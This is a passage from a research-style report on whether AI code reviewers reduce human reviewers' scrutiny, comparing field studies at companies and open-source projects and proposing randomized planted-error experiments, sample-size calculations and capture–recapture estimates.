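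All the doctors in both studies had learned the basics without AI, so neither study can show whether people who train with AI from the start, as many junior developers now do, acquire the full skill.

### From mammograms to code

A code reviewer who sees AI comments, like a radiologist who sees marks on a mammogram, has to judge what the software has flagged and keep searching everywhere else. The results of Alberdi and colleagues are therefore a reasonable warning that reviewers may miss bugs the AI doesn't comment on. Code review could also easily copy the order used in MASAI, where radiologists took a first look before the marks appeared.

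MASAI's routing of scans resembles Meta's RADAR, which sends risky code changes to people and lets safe ones through. But in the Swedish trial, at least one person still read every woman's scans, and most women lost only the second of two readers. Many code changes have only one reviewer, so removing that reviewer, or keeping one who only glances at the change, takes away more human review than MASAI did.

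A radiologist in screening looks for one disease in a few standard views, and the risk score is for that same disease. A code reviewer looks for many kinds of problems, from security holes to designs that will be hard to change later. An AI reviewer's low-risk verdict may cover only some of these problems, so relaxing on low-risk changes is less safe than relaxing on low-risk scans.

Software companies also have no equivalent of a cancer registry. They record incidents and reverts, but many defects never cause either, and nobody systematically traces those that do back to the review that missed them. Without something like an interval cancer count, a team could see that its AI reviewer was finding many bugs but not whether its human reviewers were missing more than before.

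MASAI's researchers fixed their workflow and software version before they started. They set a minimum detection rate and were prepared to stop the trial if detection was below it when they checked after 80,000 women. They also barred radiologists with two years' experience or less from reading alone in the AI group. Even after those results, England began its own trial in November 2026, and CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. By contrast, a software team can turn on an AI reviewer for every code change in an afternoon, and the vendor may replace the underlying model a few weeks later.

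## What happened to human code review after AI reviewers arrived

Few software teams that adopted an AI reviewer ran a trial like MASAI, but their code-hosting systems recorded who reviewed each change, when, and what they wrote, so researchers can compare human review before and after the AI arrived. In some of these comparisons, people reviewed a smaller share of changes or wrote fewer comments after the AI arrived, as we would expect if they had relaxed. But the amount of human scrutiny can also fall even if each reviewer is as careful as before.

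### Replacement by policy and by volume

When an organisation lets an AI approve some changes by itself, as Meta did with RADAR, people stop reviewing those changes because the rules no longer require it.

Replacement by volume happens when code arrives faster than people can read it. Suppose ten reviewers each spend five hours a week on review and their colleagues open 100 pull requests a week, so each pull request gets 30 minutes. If AI coding assistants raise the number to 300 and the team adds five reviewers, each pull request gets 15 minutes, although every reviewer still spends five hours a week on review. Review time per pull request would fall by the same amount if the team had no AI reviewer.

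These causes should produce different patterns. A policy ends human review of the changes it exempts on the date it takes effect. More changes to review means less attention for each one, but each reviewer's total output should hold steady or rise, and queues may lengthen. If people relax because of the AI, they should review less even when their workload hasn't grown, and mainly on changes the AI has checked.

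The causes can also reinforce each other. A manager may let the AI approve changes to shorten a long review queue, and a reviewer without time to read everything may rely on the AI.

### A company that tripled its pull requests

The most detailed record comes from the business software company that He and colleagues studied. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study period, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

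The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68% as AI review spread. The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include written comments. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that humans approved without commenting stayed near 50%.

Combining these rounded figures gives a rough picture of the totals, starting from 100 pull requests before the growth.

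| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Commented reviews per reviewer, relative to before | 1 | 1.1 |
| Silent approvals per reviewer, relative to before | 1 | 1.9 |

After AI reviewers arrived, about nine times as many pull requests went through with no human review. Yet each reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before and approved about twice as many without comment. The median reviewer showed the same pattern, still writing about three reviews with comments a month.

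The share of pull requests with a human comment seems to have fallen from 39% to 21% because the number of pull requests grew. If every reviewer had kept commenting on exactly as many pull requests as before, that growth would have cut the share to about 19%.

The waiting times also suggest overload. Among pull requests that received a human review with comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the growth, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. Reviewers who had relaxed should have cleared their queue faster. But by 2026 a much smaller share of pull requests got this kind of review, and those may have been the harder ones.

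However, reviewers could have commented on more than three reviews a month. As their load doubled, they approved almost all of the extra changes without comment. They may have had no time, since they were also producing more code themselves, or they may have trusted the AI reviewer to catch what they skipped. The record doesn't show how long anyone spent reading before approving.

A policy change also contributed to the 21-point fall in human coverage. Late in the period, the company began to let some pull requests through with only an AI approval. He and colleagues don't report how much of the fall came from this rule and how much from reviewers who didn't get to a change.

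### Why the company's data can't isolate the AI reviewer

Researchers would need similar teams that got the AI reviewer at different times, or not at all, to estimate how it affected human review, but everyone at this company got it at about the same time. After June 2025, 82% of pull requests received an automated review, whether or not their author used AI that month.

He and colleagues could estimate how AI assistants affected the amount of code each developer produced because developers started using them in different months. They had no such variation for the AI reviewer, so they only describe the trends in human review and don't estimate the reviewer's effect on them. The productivity target and new models arrived in the same period, while the share of AI-written code rose and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

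They compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, people were no less likely to review the AI-authored ones. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on them, and the time from first review to merge was about 20% longer. So reviewers were not approving AI-written code with less scrutiny than other code. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of adding an AI reviewer, though, because it groups pull requests by who wrote the code, and most in both groups had an AI review.

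The average number of human comments per pull request rose after the target date, compared with the same developer's earlier months, even though the share of reviews with comments fell. Reviewers may have concentrated their comments on fewer changes. The count might also include authors' replies to the AI reviewer, which aren't human scrutiny of the code.

The reduction in human review had no visible effect on the share of reverts, and in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in human and AI reviewers' combined ability to catch defects.

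A slower decline is still possible. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall (1.8-fold) or those for new features (2.1-fold). The extra fixes might have repaired old defects that nobody had had time to fix, or new ones that review had missed. He and colleagues had no issue-tracker data to distinguish the two.

### Maintainers who adopted Copilot

Open-source projects offer a better comparison because they adopted AI review at different times. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. GitHub released a public preview of its Copilot reviewer in February 2025. From March 2024 to February 2026, the study followed 689 maintainers who began using the reviewer and 1,902 who did not, across 3,937 projects written mainly in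 Python.

The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among adopters with the change over the same months among maintainers who had not adopted. After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each.

The rise in review comments may not mean that maintainers put in more effort, because the count may include Copilot's own comments. The paper defines the measure only as the number of review comments per pull request that the maintainer checked, and does not state whether Copilot's comments are excluded. It also describes maintainers as reviewing more comments, not writing more.

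Copilot's own comments could account for the entire 14% increase. The 14% applies to one plus the number of comments, because the researchers added one before taking logarithms. At the average logged value, this is a rise from about 1.2 comments per pull request to about 1.5, which Copilot could produce by leaving one comment on every third pull request. Replies to Copilot from pull request authors would also raise the count. The increase is therefore not good evidence that people checked code more closely.

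The rise in pull requests suggests that an AI reviewer can itself increase their number. Xu and colleagues expected contributors to submit more when they could count on instant feedback. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month after adoption, then fell, eventually below the comparison group's. Pull requests from bots, mostly simple programs that open routine updates, kept rising.

The first-month jump may be partly an artefact of dating adoption from Copilot's first appearance among a maintainer's reviews, which is more likely to fall in a month when the maintainer handles many pull requests. The researchers left out each maintainer's first Copilot-reviewed pull request, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

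Even if the whole 10% is real, it is much smaller than the tripling at the company He and colleagues studied, and very unlikely to have forced maintainers to skim. Pull requests from people also became smaller after adoption, with about 14% fewer added lines and 34% fewer files.

Pull requests from people merged slightly faster when Copilot reviewed them, with a 4% higher chance of merging at any given moment. For pull requests from bots, Copilot review was associated with a chance about 21% lower. Maintainers might have merged people's changes sooner because they read less, or because authors had already fixed what Copilot found.

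### More lines for each human comment

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that AI laboratories regularly test whether their staff understand the work that AI does for them. To show why, they measured human review in 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces, with October 2025 to June 2026.

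They sorted merged pull requests into three groups. The first came from 42 high-volume accounts, each of which had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, usually with automation. They split the rest by whether the pull request carried a trace of AI use, such as a coding tool's signature.

People reviewed 77% of pull requests with no trace of AI in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026. They reviewed 71% of those with a trace of AI in June 2026. This gap mostly reflects which projects used AI, since it disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors instead of pull requests.

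Bodkin and colleagues' monthly counts can also be used to calculate figures for all accounts together. In the table, "ordinary accounts" are those outside the high-volume group, and the last three rows cover only their pull requests with no trace of AI.

| | First quarter of 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review, ordinary accounts | 77% | 77% |
| Human review, high-volume accounts | 49% | 20% |
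| High-volume accounts' share of merged pull requests | 5% | 15% |
| Human review, all accounts | 76% | 68% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 |

Human review coverage fell by eight percentage points overall, although people reviewed the same share of ordinary accounts' work as before. The entire drop came from high-volume accounts, which contributed a larger share of the pull requests and got less review on each. A manager who saw only the overall figure might conclude that reviewers had become careless.

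Much of that fall comes from repositories that became active during the period. In the 332 repositories active throughout, overall coverage rose from about 76% to 78%. Projects may have decided not to review bulk automated changes, which would be replacement by policy, but Bodkin and colleagues did not examine what those changes contained.

Comments per thousand lines halved in both the fixed set of repositories and the full sample. Bodkin and colleagues regard this as a sign that reviewers were paying less attention. However, comments per reviewed pull request fell by only about a quarter. Nearly two thirds of the drop per thousand lines happened because pull requests got longer.

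Higher code volume could again explain this pattern. People left almost as many comments on each change as before, but each change contained far more code. If the extra lines were ordinary code, each line probably got less attention. But the line count also includes generated files and code copied from other projects, which reviewers have good reason to skip.

The remaining quarter could come from human reviewers relaxing, better code, or AI reviewers making some human comments unnecessary. The study can't separate these causes because it grouped changes by whether an AI helped write them, not by whether an AI reviewed them. The group with no trace of AI probably also contains more and more AI-written code, since many tools leave no signature.

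### One short comment after the agent

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied how people and AI reviewers take turns in 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. They divided each project's history into three eras. The first had no generative AI reviewers. The second began when a language model first commented on a change, and the third when the project first used an AI agent, which can look through the project and run tools before it comments.

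When an agent opened the review or several agents took part, the agents did the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases. They posted a summary of the change, and a person then replied with a single short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The project then merged the change.

People wrote a median of four comments when a person commented first and a language model joined later, compared with two when no AI took part. This seems to suggest that people do less when the AI goes first, as concerns about steered attention and loafing would predict.

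However, the comparison is partly circular. Zhong and colleagues used a statistical model to group reviews by their sequence of human and AI comments, so reviews in which people wrote little tended to be grouped together. People may also call in an AI when a discussion is already long and difficult. Short exchanges are also common without AI. In projects that had adopted language-model reviewers early and heavily, 61% of the later human-only reviews ended after two turns.

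Average review time per thousand lines fell in the two groups of projects where agents arrived gradually or rapidly after little earlier use of language-model reviewers. It went from 8.5 days to 6.0 in one group and from 10.4 to 5.9 in the other. As with the comment rates, dividing by lines can mislead, because the time per thousand lines also falls if pull requests get longer and reviewers take as long over each as before.

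Zhong and colleagues also counted "review smells", warning signs of a poor review process, and found more of them when AI took part. Most of the increase came from a rule that flags a pull request if one reviewer handles at least half of its author's work. An AI reviewer that runs on every change in a project triggers this rule automatically. The increase may reflect a lack of variety in reviewers, but it isn't evidence that people reviewed less carefully.

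The study can't show whether the share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell. It includes only reviewed pull requests and counts AI as a reviewer, so a change that an agent inspected and nobody but its author opened would appear as reviewed. The data therefore can't show whether teams replaced human review with AI as a matter of policy.

### Comment counts at Beko and Atlassian

Two companies measured how many comments their staff wrote. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) studied Beko, a home-appliance maker whose software division added an AI reviewer based on GPT-4. They analysed 4,335 pull requests from three projects. Of these, 1,568 came after the AI reviewer was added, and it left an average of 3.65 comments on each.

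| | Human comments per pull request, before and after | Time to close, before and after (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| First project | 0.14 → 0.29 | 2:48 → 4:38 |
| Second project | 0.37 → 0.08 | 6:06 → 3:07 |
| Third project | 0.50 → 0.49 | 20:22 → 30:51 |
| All three | 0.31 → 0.28 | 5:52 → 8:20 |

Human comments fell overall, but the fall was not statistically significant, and projects differed widely. Comments doubled in one project and fell by more than three quarters in another, and both changes were significant. Closing times also rose in the first project and fell in the second.

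The second project looks most like a case of reviewers relaxing, since they wrote less and finished sooner. But code authors also saw the AI's comments, and they marked 74% of these as resolved across the three projects. If they fixed those problems before a colleague looked, the colleague had less to comment on. Cihan and colleagues also had no comparison projects, and most of their data after the AI arrived came from the summer, when many staff were on holiday.

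People at Beko also rarely commented before the AI arrived. They averaged 0.31 comments per pull request, so at least 69% of pull requests had none, and comment counts are a poor measure of how carefully people read those changes. One developer did worry that reviewers would assume the AI had already flagged anything important.

Atlassian, which makes software for managing projects and code, reports a much clearer fall in human comments. It ran its Rovo Dev AI reviewer in more than 1,900 of its own repositories for over a year. Human-written comments fell by 35.6%, and the median time to complete a pull request fell by 30.8%. Developers changed their code in response to about 39% of the AI's comments, compared with 44% of human comments.

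Atlassian presents the drop in comments as a reduced workload that freed engineers for more complex tasks. That may be right. If the AI raises 36% of the points that people would have raised, and people don't repeat them, human comments fall by 36% even if people review just as carefully as before.

A reviewer who assumed that the AI had found everything would also write fewer comments. To check whether this happened, Atlassian would need to know how many of the problems missed by the AI were still caught by people. Its account doesn't include that figure. It doesn't include a comparison group either, so a change in the amount or kind of code could also have contributed to the drop in comments. The account doesn't mention letting the AI approve changes, and a person still made the final decision.

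Atlassian sells this reviewer to other companies, so it has a reason to present fewer human comments as good news. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the system for a research audience, but all eleven authors list Atlassian as an affiliation.

### Quieter reviews before language models

People also talked less after much simpler tools were added to code review. *Quality Gatekeepers* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,194 open-source projects that had adopted a review bot. In nearly all of them, the bot only reported how much of the code the project's automated tests covered and could not find bugs in a change.

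The researchers followed each project for a year before and a year after it adopted the bot. They fitted a trend line to each period and tested whether the level or slope changed at adoption. After adoption, projects merged more pull requests and rejected fewer, and people exchanged fewer comments.

In interviews, maintainers said that the bot's reports made them more confident about merging a change. Contributors could see what was wrong and fix it without waiting for a maintainer to ask. The extra confidence could have reduced discussion by leading maintainers to look less closely, while the contributors' fixes would have reduced it by making some comments unnecessary.

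Before this study, Wessel and colleagues had examined two projects in detail. Comments increased after the bot arrived in one project and did not change significantly in the other, so the researchers expected an increase in the larger sample, but comments decreased. The three projects at Beko, which changed in different directions, are equally weak evidence of what usually happens.

Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik reported a similar effect of automated testing in 2020. After projects began running their tests automatically on every pull request, people wrote up to one fewer comment per pull request, but pull request authors revised their changes about as often as before. The tests seem to have replaced some of the reviewers' comments. A fall in human comments after a project adds an AI reviewer could have largely the same explanation.

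### The field studies compared

None of these studies assigned an AI reviewer at random or measured how often people caught the errors it missed. Meta's trials of AI-written patches were randomised, but they measured time rather than the errors people caught. The rise in approvals among people who repeatedly review AI agents' code is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows whether the code improved.

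The field data support replacement by volume better than relaxing. Growth in volume was enough to account for the falling share of commented reviews at the company He and colleagues studied, and longer pull requests explain most of the fall in comments per line that Bodkin and colleagues found. Replacement by policy certainly happened at the company He and colleagues studied, though its size is unknown. Reviewers could have relaxed in any of the studies without these measures detecting it.

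| Study | Design | Measure | Direction | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | One company over 28 months, with no comparison group for AI review | Share of pull requests with any human review; share with a human comment | Both down | Tripled volume, plus AI approval late in the period |
| Xu and colleagues | Adopting maintainers compared with others over the same months | Review comments per pull request | Up | Copilot's own comments may be in the count |
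| Bodkin and colleagues | Public repositories in early 2024 and from late 2025 | Human review rate for ordinary accounts; human comments per 1,000 lines | Rate steady; comments down by half | Longer pull requests; no split by AI review |
| Zhong and colleagues | Project histories divided into eras; reviews grouped by who commented when | Human comments in each kind of review | Few after an agent opens; more when a person opens and AI joins | Groups formed from the comment sequences themselves |
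| Cihan and colleagues | Three projects at one company, before and after | Human comments per pull request | No clear change overall; up in one project, down in another | Authors' earlier fixes; season; no comparison projects |
| Atlassian | One company's repositories over a year of adoption | Human-written comments | Down by 35.6% | AI comments replacing human ones; no comparison group described |
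| Wessel and colleagues | Trends in 1,194 projects around the arrival of a rule-based bot | Human comments per pull request | Down | Contributors fixing problems without discussion |

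## How to measure whether human scrutiny has fallen

A team that wants to know whether its reviewers have relaxed has the same problem as the field studies, because the readily available numbers are all proxies. To measure residual detection directly, the team needs errors whose locations are already known and a group of reviewers who work without the AI's comments.

### What the usual proxies capture

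| Proxy | What it captures | One way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Human review coverage | Whether anyone but the author reviewed the change | Stays level if people still approve every change but stop reading |
| Human comments per change | How much reviewers write | Falls if authors fix the AI's findings first and leave less to say |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | How much reviewers write for the amount of code | Falls if changes contain more generated files that nobody needs to read |
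| Review time | How long reviewers spend, or how long authors wait | Rises if reviewers have to dismiss wrong AI comments |
| Silent approvals | How often people approve without writing anything | Stay level if people write "looks good" on changes they skimmed |
| Reverts | How often a merged change causes enough trouble to undo | Stay level if the AI catches more errors while people catch fewer |

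Even coverage depends on who counts as an independent reviewer. In a study of public GitHub projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of pull requests written by AI agents had no reviewer except the developer who had set the agent to work, while 21.5% of pull requests written by people had been examined only by the developer who wrote them. The developer who set the agent to work can defensibly be counted as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work. Agents' code appears to get more independent review than people's code under the first definition, and less under the second.

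Comment counts have a different weakness, since most comments are style corrections, minor improvements and questions about intent rather than reports of defects, according to research cited in *The End of Code Review*. A tool that only fixes formatting could therefore cut the count sharply even if reviewers were just as careful. The count also depends on who wrote the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people, so a team that adopts AI assistants may see more discussion without any increase in care. Reading the comments doesn't solve this, since the people whose approval rates rose in the study by Yu and colleagues barely changed how they worded their comments.

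When Meta set out to speed up reviews, it worried that people would start approving changes without reading them. It therefore also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change, and expected it to fall if people began rubber-stamping (Meta, 2022). Eyeball Time is a better measure than the hours until approval, which are mostly waiting. But it may not reveal every drop in scrutiny, since people in the circuit-board experiment searched for about as long with the robot as without it and still seemed to miss more defects.

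Reviewers can also spend more time on code without reading it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 32 software practitioners reviewed four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as the work of a fictional AI tool. Different participants saw the same lines with and without the label. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer where it was complex. The researchers measured thoroughness by how far the eyes jumped between stops, because short jumps suggest line-by-line reading rather than skimming. The label made no difference to that distance, although many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly.

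Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at signals in combination, for example whether review time drops while the approval rate stays constant, or whether review time fails to rise as the work gets more complex. Such patterns are harder to explain away than a single number, but reviewers who have become faster with practice would also produce the first one. They also warn that tracking these signals is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to it. For example, a reviewer whose viewing time is tracked can leave the review window open while away.

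### Randomising what the reviewer sees

A team can measure relaxation directly with a randomized experiment. It runs the same AI reviewer on every change, then randomly decides whether to show the AI's output to the human reviewer or hide it. Because this decision comes after the AI's review, it can't affect which errors the AI misses. If the team knows where the errors are, it can list the AI's misses in both groups and compare the share that people catch. Any drop in that share when reviewers see the AI's output measures how much they have relaxed.

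Random assignment also makes the problems the AI misses equally hard to find, on average, in both groups. Code authors must not see the AI's comments until the human reviewer has finished, or they would fix some of the code in only one group.

The same data can be used to calculate how much of the AI's benefit is offset by reviewers relaxing. Suppose reviewers in the shadow group catch 60% of all errors and 50% of those the AI misses, while reviewers who see the AI's comments catch 40% of those it misses. If the AI catches half of all errors and reviewers keep all its valid findings, together they catch 70% of errors. They would have caught 75% if reviewers had not relaxed. Adding the AI therefore raised detection from 60% by 10 percentage points instead of 15, so a third of the benefit was offset. The team should also record how many valid AI comments reviewers dismiss, since that loss has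 a different remedy.

A drop in residual detection could mean that reviewers try less hard because an AI has checked the code, or that the AI's comments draw their attention to the wrong places. A third group of reviewers, who know that an AI has checked the change but don't see its comments, can help separate these explanations. The percentages below are invented to show how to read the result.

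| Group | What reviewers believe | What they see | Residual detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | No AI is helping | No AI comments | 50% |
| Told only | An AI has checked, and its findings are withheld | No AI comments | 46% |
| Visible | An AI has checked | The AI's comments | 40% |

Here, knowing about the AI lowers detection by four points, and seeing its comments lowers it by another six. Those six points aren't all due to the comments steering reviewers' attention, because good comments also increase people's trust in the AI. The location of the missed errors can help separate steering from a general loss of effort, since steering should reduce detection most in code far from any AI comment, whereas a loss of effort should reduce it everywhere.

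People in the told-only group have to believe in a check they can't see. Cymek simulated one in the letter-search experiments, using computers that weren't connected. Partners logged in together, the second inspector waited about eight minutes for the first to get ahead, and an icon flashed whenever a batch of images supposedly arrived. A software team would need only an honest notice that the AI has finished and that its findings will follow later. The notice has to make clear that the findings are withheld, because a reviewer who sees an empty list may conclude that the AI found nothing.

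The shadow group is harder to arrange. Reviewers who know that their company runs an AI on every change will behave like the told-only group, even if they never see its findings. The organisers could promise them that no AI finding will reach anyone before the merge, but then the company would ship bugs that its AI had already found. As a compromise, an engineer outside the team could read the hidden findings and step in only when one is dangerous. Reviewers would have to agree beforehand to a study that withholds some details until the end.

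### By change or by reviewer

An experiment can randomize by change or by reviewer. Randomizing by change lets researchers compare each reviewer with themselves, which removes differences in skill between reviewers. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) used this approach to study labels on code. Each participant reviewed four snippets, one for each combination of author seniority (junior or senior) and stated AI use (used or not used). The researchers shuffled which snippet got which combination.

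Randomizing by change has a serious drawback, because habits carry over from one change to the next. A reviewer who relaxes on changes with AI comments may also read changes without them less carefully. Residual detection then falls in both groups, and the experiment shows little difference even if scrutiny has fallen sharply. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* found no sign that seeing a label on one file affected how people read the next, but its sessions lasted an hour. The Polish doctors whose detection fell on days without AI had been using it for weeks or months.

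Randomly assigning individual reviewers lets each person settle into one way of working. But colleagues still talk, and an author who expects the AI to check everything may write sloppier code for both groups. Randomly assigning whole teams reduces these problems but leaves fewer units to compare. With either method, a company can plant some errors before anyone has the AI. If the shadow group later catches a smaller share of planted errors, the AI's effects may have spread to it.

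The experiment also has to run long enough for the novelty to wear off and for trust to build. Reviewers may check every AI comment out of curiosity in the first few weeks, and some may relax only after seeing the AI succeed many times. A two-week trial could therefore miss relaxation that appears after six months. The organisers should decide in advance to compare the first and last months, and they should record which version of the AI reviewed each change. If the vendor updates the model during the experiment, the comparison between groups stays fair because both get the same version in any given week. But a change in the size of the effect over time could then be due to the new model rather than growing trust.

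### How many errors the experiment needs

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be residual detection in the two groups. The number of AI-missed errors needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a fall from 50% to 40%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 384. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so about 390 is a sensible target.

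That figure treats every error as independent, but one careful reviewer will catch most of the errors they meet and one careless reviewer will miss most of theirs. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of the variation that comes from differences between reviewers. If the company randomises by reviewer and each person meets *k* of the AI's misses, the required number grows by a factor of

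1 + (*k* − 1)ρ

With ten misses per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the number of misses needed rises to about 740 per group, spread over 74 reviewers. If the company randomises by change instead, differences between reviewers mostly cancel out and the number needed falls to about 350 per group, assuming the comments affect everyone equally.

The team also has to plant more errors than it needs, because the AI will catch some of them.

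| How the team randomises | AI-missed errors per group | To plant per group if the AI catches 50% | To plant per group if the AI catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all errors were independent | 390 | 780 | 1,950 |
| By reviewer | 740 | 1,480 | 3,700 |
| By change | 350 | 700 | 1,750 |

With an AI that catches half the errors, an experiment with two groups of reviewers needs 2,960 planted errors. The company that He and colleagues studied could have reached that number by planting an error in about one of every 66 pull requests over 28 months. Most companies are much smaller, but they can save work by running the AI on candidate errors first and planting mainly those it misses. They still need to check which errors the AI catches during the experiment, because its results vary from run to run.

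Smaller effects soon become impractical to detect. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% requires four times as many errors. To confirm the four-point gap between the shadow and told-only groups in the invented example, a team would need about 2,450 errors that the AI missed in each group, before allowing for differences between reviewers. At best, most teams could measure the total relaxation but would have to guess at its causes.

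Ignoring clustering can make a difference look statistically significant when it isn't. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared AI review systems on planted defects. One system scored 22 out of 24 and another scored 14 out of 24. The difference looked significant (*p* = 0.017), but not after a correction for related results within the same case (*p* = 0.0625).

### Planting errors that people will believe

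Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats for years. Their X-ray machines can insert a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. Screeners see threats more often and get feedback on their performance, and the airport gets a score for each screener. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before resuming work.

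At one airport, screeners caught 88% of the fake threats that software projected into X-ray images. But 51 professional screeners who rated 600 of the images judged about a third of them unrealistic. In some, the software had placed a weapon so that it seemed to pass through another object. Others showed a scene that made no sense, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag.

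Odd-looking threats are probably easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues expect the 88% to overstate how many real threats screeners would catch. They still think the scores can be used to compare screeners, since people who do well on projected threats also do well on a separate certification test. A relaxation experiment also compares groups, so it can tolerate some bias in the overall detection rate. But if a planted bug is so strange that even a skimming reviewer notices it, both groups will catch it and the experiment won't show a difference between them.

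The most believable software errors are probably real ones, so a team can take bugs from its own history that once got past review and reintroduce them into similar code. It can insert them into a colleague's pull request or prepare whole pull requests in advance. Airports have a similar choice, and some screening systems use complete images prepared and checked beforehand, but this works only where screeners can't see the actual bag. Prepared pull requests are easier to check for realism, but they need a plausible author and purpose. Inserting a bug into a colleague's pull request requires their cooperation, because otherwise they will be confused when a reviewer objects to a line they didn't write.

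Some changes should contain no planted errors, like one of the four snippets in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*. The team can then count false alarms. Without that count, reviewers who object to everything would look more perceptive than they are.

Planting errors also changes the scrutiny it is meant to measure. Airports insert fake threats into X-ray images to keep screeners alert, but in an experiment the extra alertness could hide a drop in scrutiny. Keeping planted errors rare and withholding individual results until the end should limit this effect, but the study would take longer.

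None of the planted errors may reach customers. Someone outside the team should keep a list of them, and the merge system should automatically block any change that still contains one, even if every reviewer has approved it. This is safer than relying on a person to remember. The organisers should also avoid planting errors in urgent fixes or in code that other developers are likely to copy before the error is removed.

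### Consent and the Linux kernel dispute

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, without asking them first. HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* reports that the researchers used false identities. According to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), they sent four patches, one of which turned out to be valid, and none got past review.

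The dispute began in April 2021, when the university submitted five more patches from a later project. The university says these were sincere but of poor quality. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable version, banned the whole university from contributing. Volunteers then rechecked 435 of its earlier contributions. HotHardware reports that 349 were correct and 39 needed fixing. The university apologised. Its researchers had kept their test bugs out of the kernel, but the loss of trust still created a great deal of work for dozens of developers.

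Readers argued about consent in the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). One of the researchers who first complained wrote that wasted time counts as harm, and that experiments on people require their consent or, in rare cases, oversight by an independent committee. Another reader thought this overblown and compared the patches to fake phishing emails that employers send to test staff. A third replied that someone senior authorises those emails and that employees have usually agreed to such monitoring in their terms of employment.

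A company that tests its own staff is closer to the phishing case, but permission in an employment contract is a low standard. The organisers can tell reviewers that planted errors will appear over the next six months without saying where. Both groups get the same warning, so the comparison stays fair, although everyone may read a little more carefully than usual. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Those uses help the reviewer, but if misses also count in performance reviews, people will reasonably start hunting for planted errors, just as some airport screeners recognise projected threats by their artificial look.

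### Counting errors nobody planted

Capture–recapture estimates the number of errors in real code from the overlap between two reviewers. Ecologists use it to count animals. If two reviewers find mostly the same errors, few probably remain, and if their lists barely overlap, many do. Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers each reviewer finds and *b* the number both find. The Chapman estimate of the total is

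*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*b* + 1) − 1

Suppose there are 100 errors, a person finds 60 of them, and an AI finds 50. If they work independently, they should both find 30 of the same errors, and the formula estimates a total of 99, which is nearly right.

But people and AI reviewers often find the same easy errors, as they did in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. If 40 errors are on both lists, the estimate drops to 75. The two lists contain 70 different errors, so the team would believe that 5 remained when there were 30. If the person can see the AI's comments and includes all 50 in their own list of 60, the estimate is 60, and the team would conclude that the pair had found everything. The team would conclude the same if the reviewer had relaxed completely and only confirmed the AI's findings. Capture–recapture therefore needs at least a shadow run.

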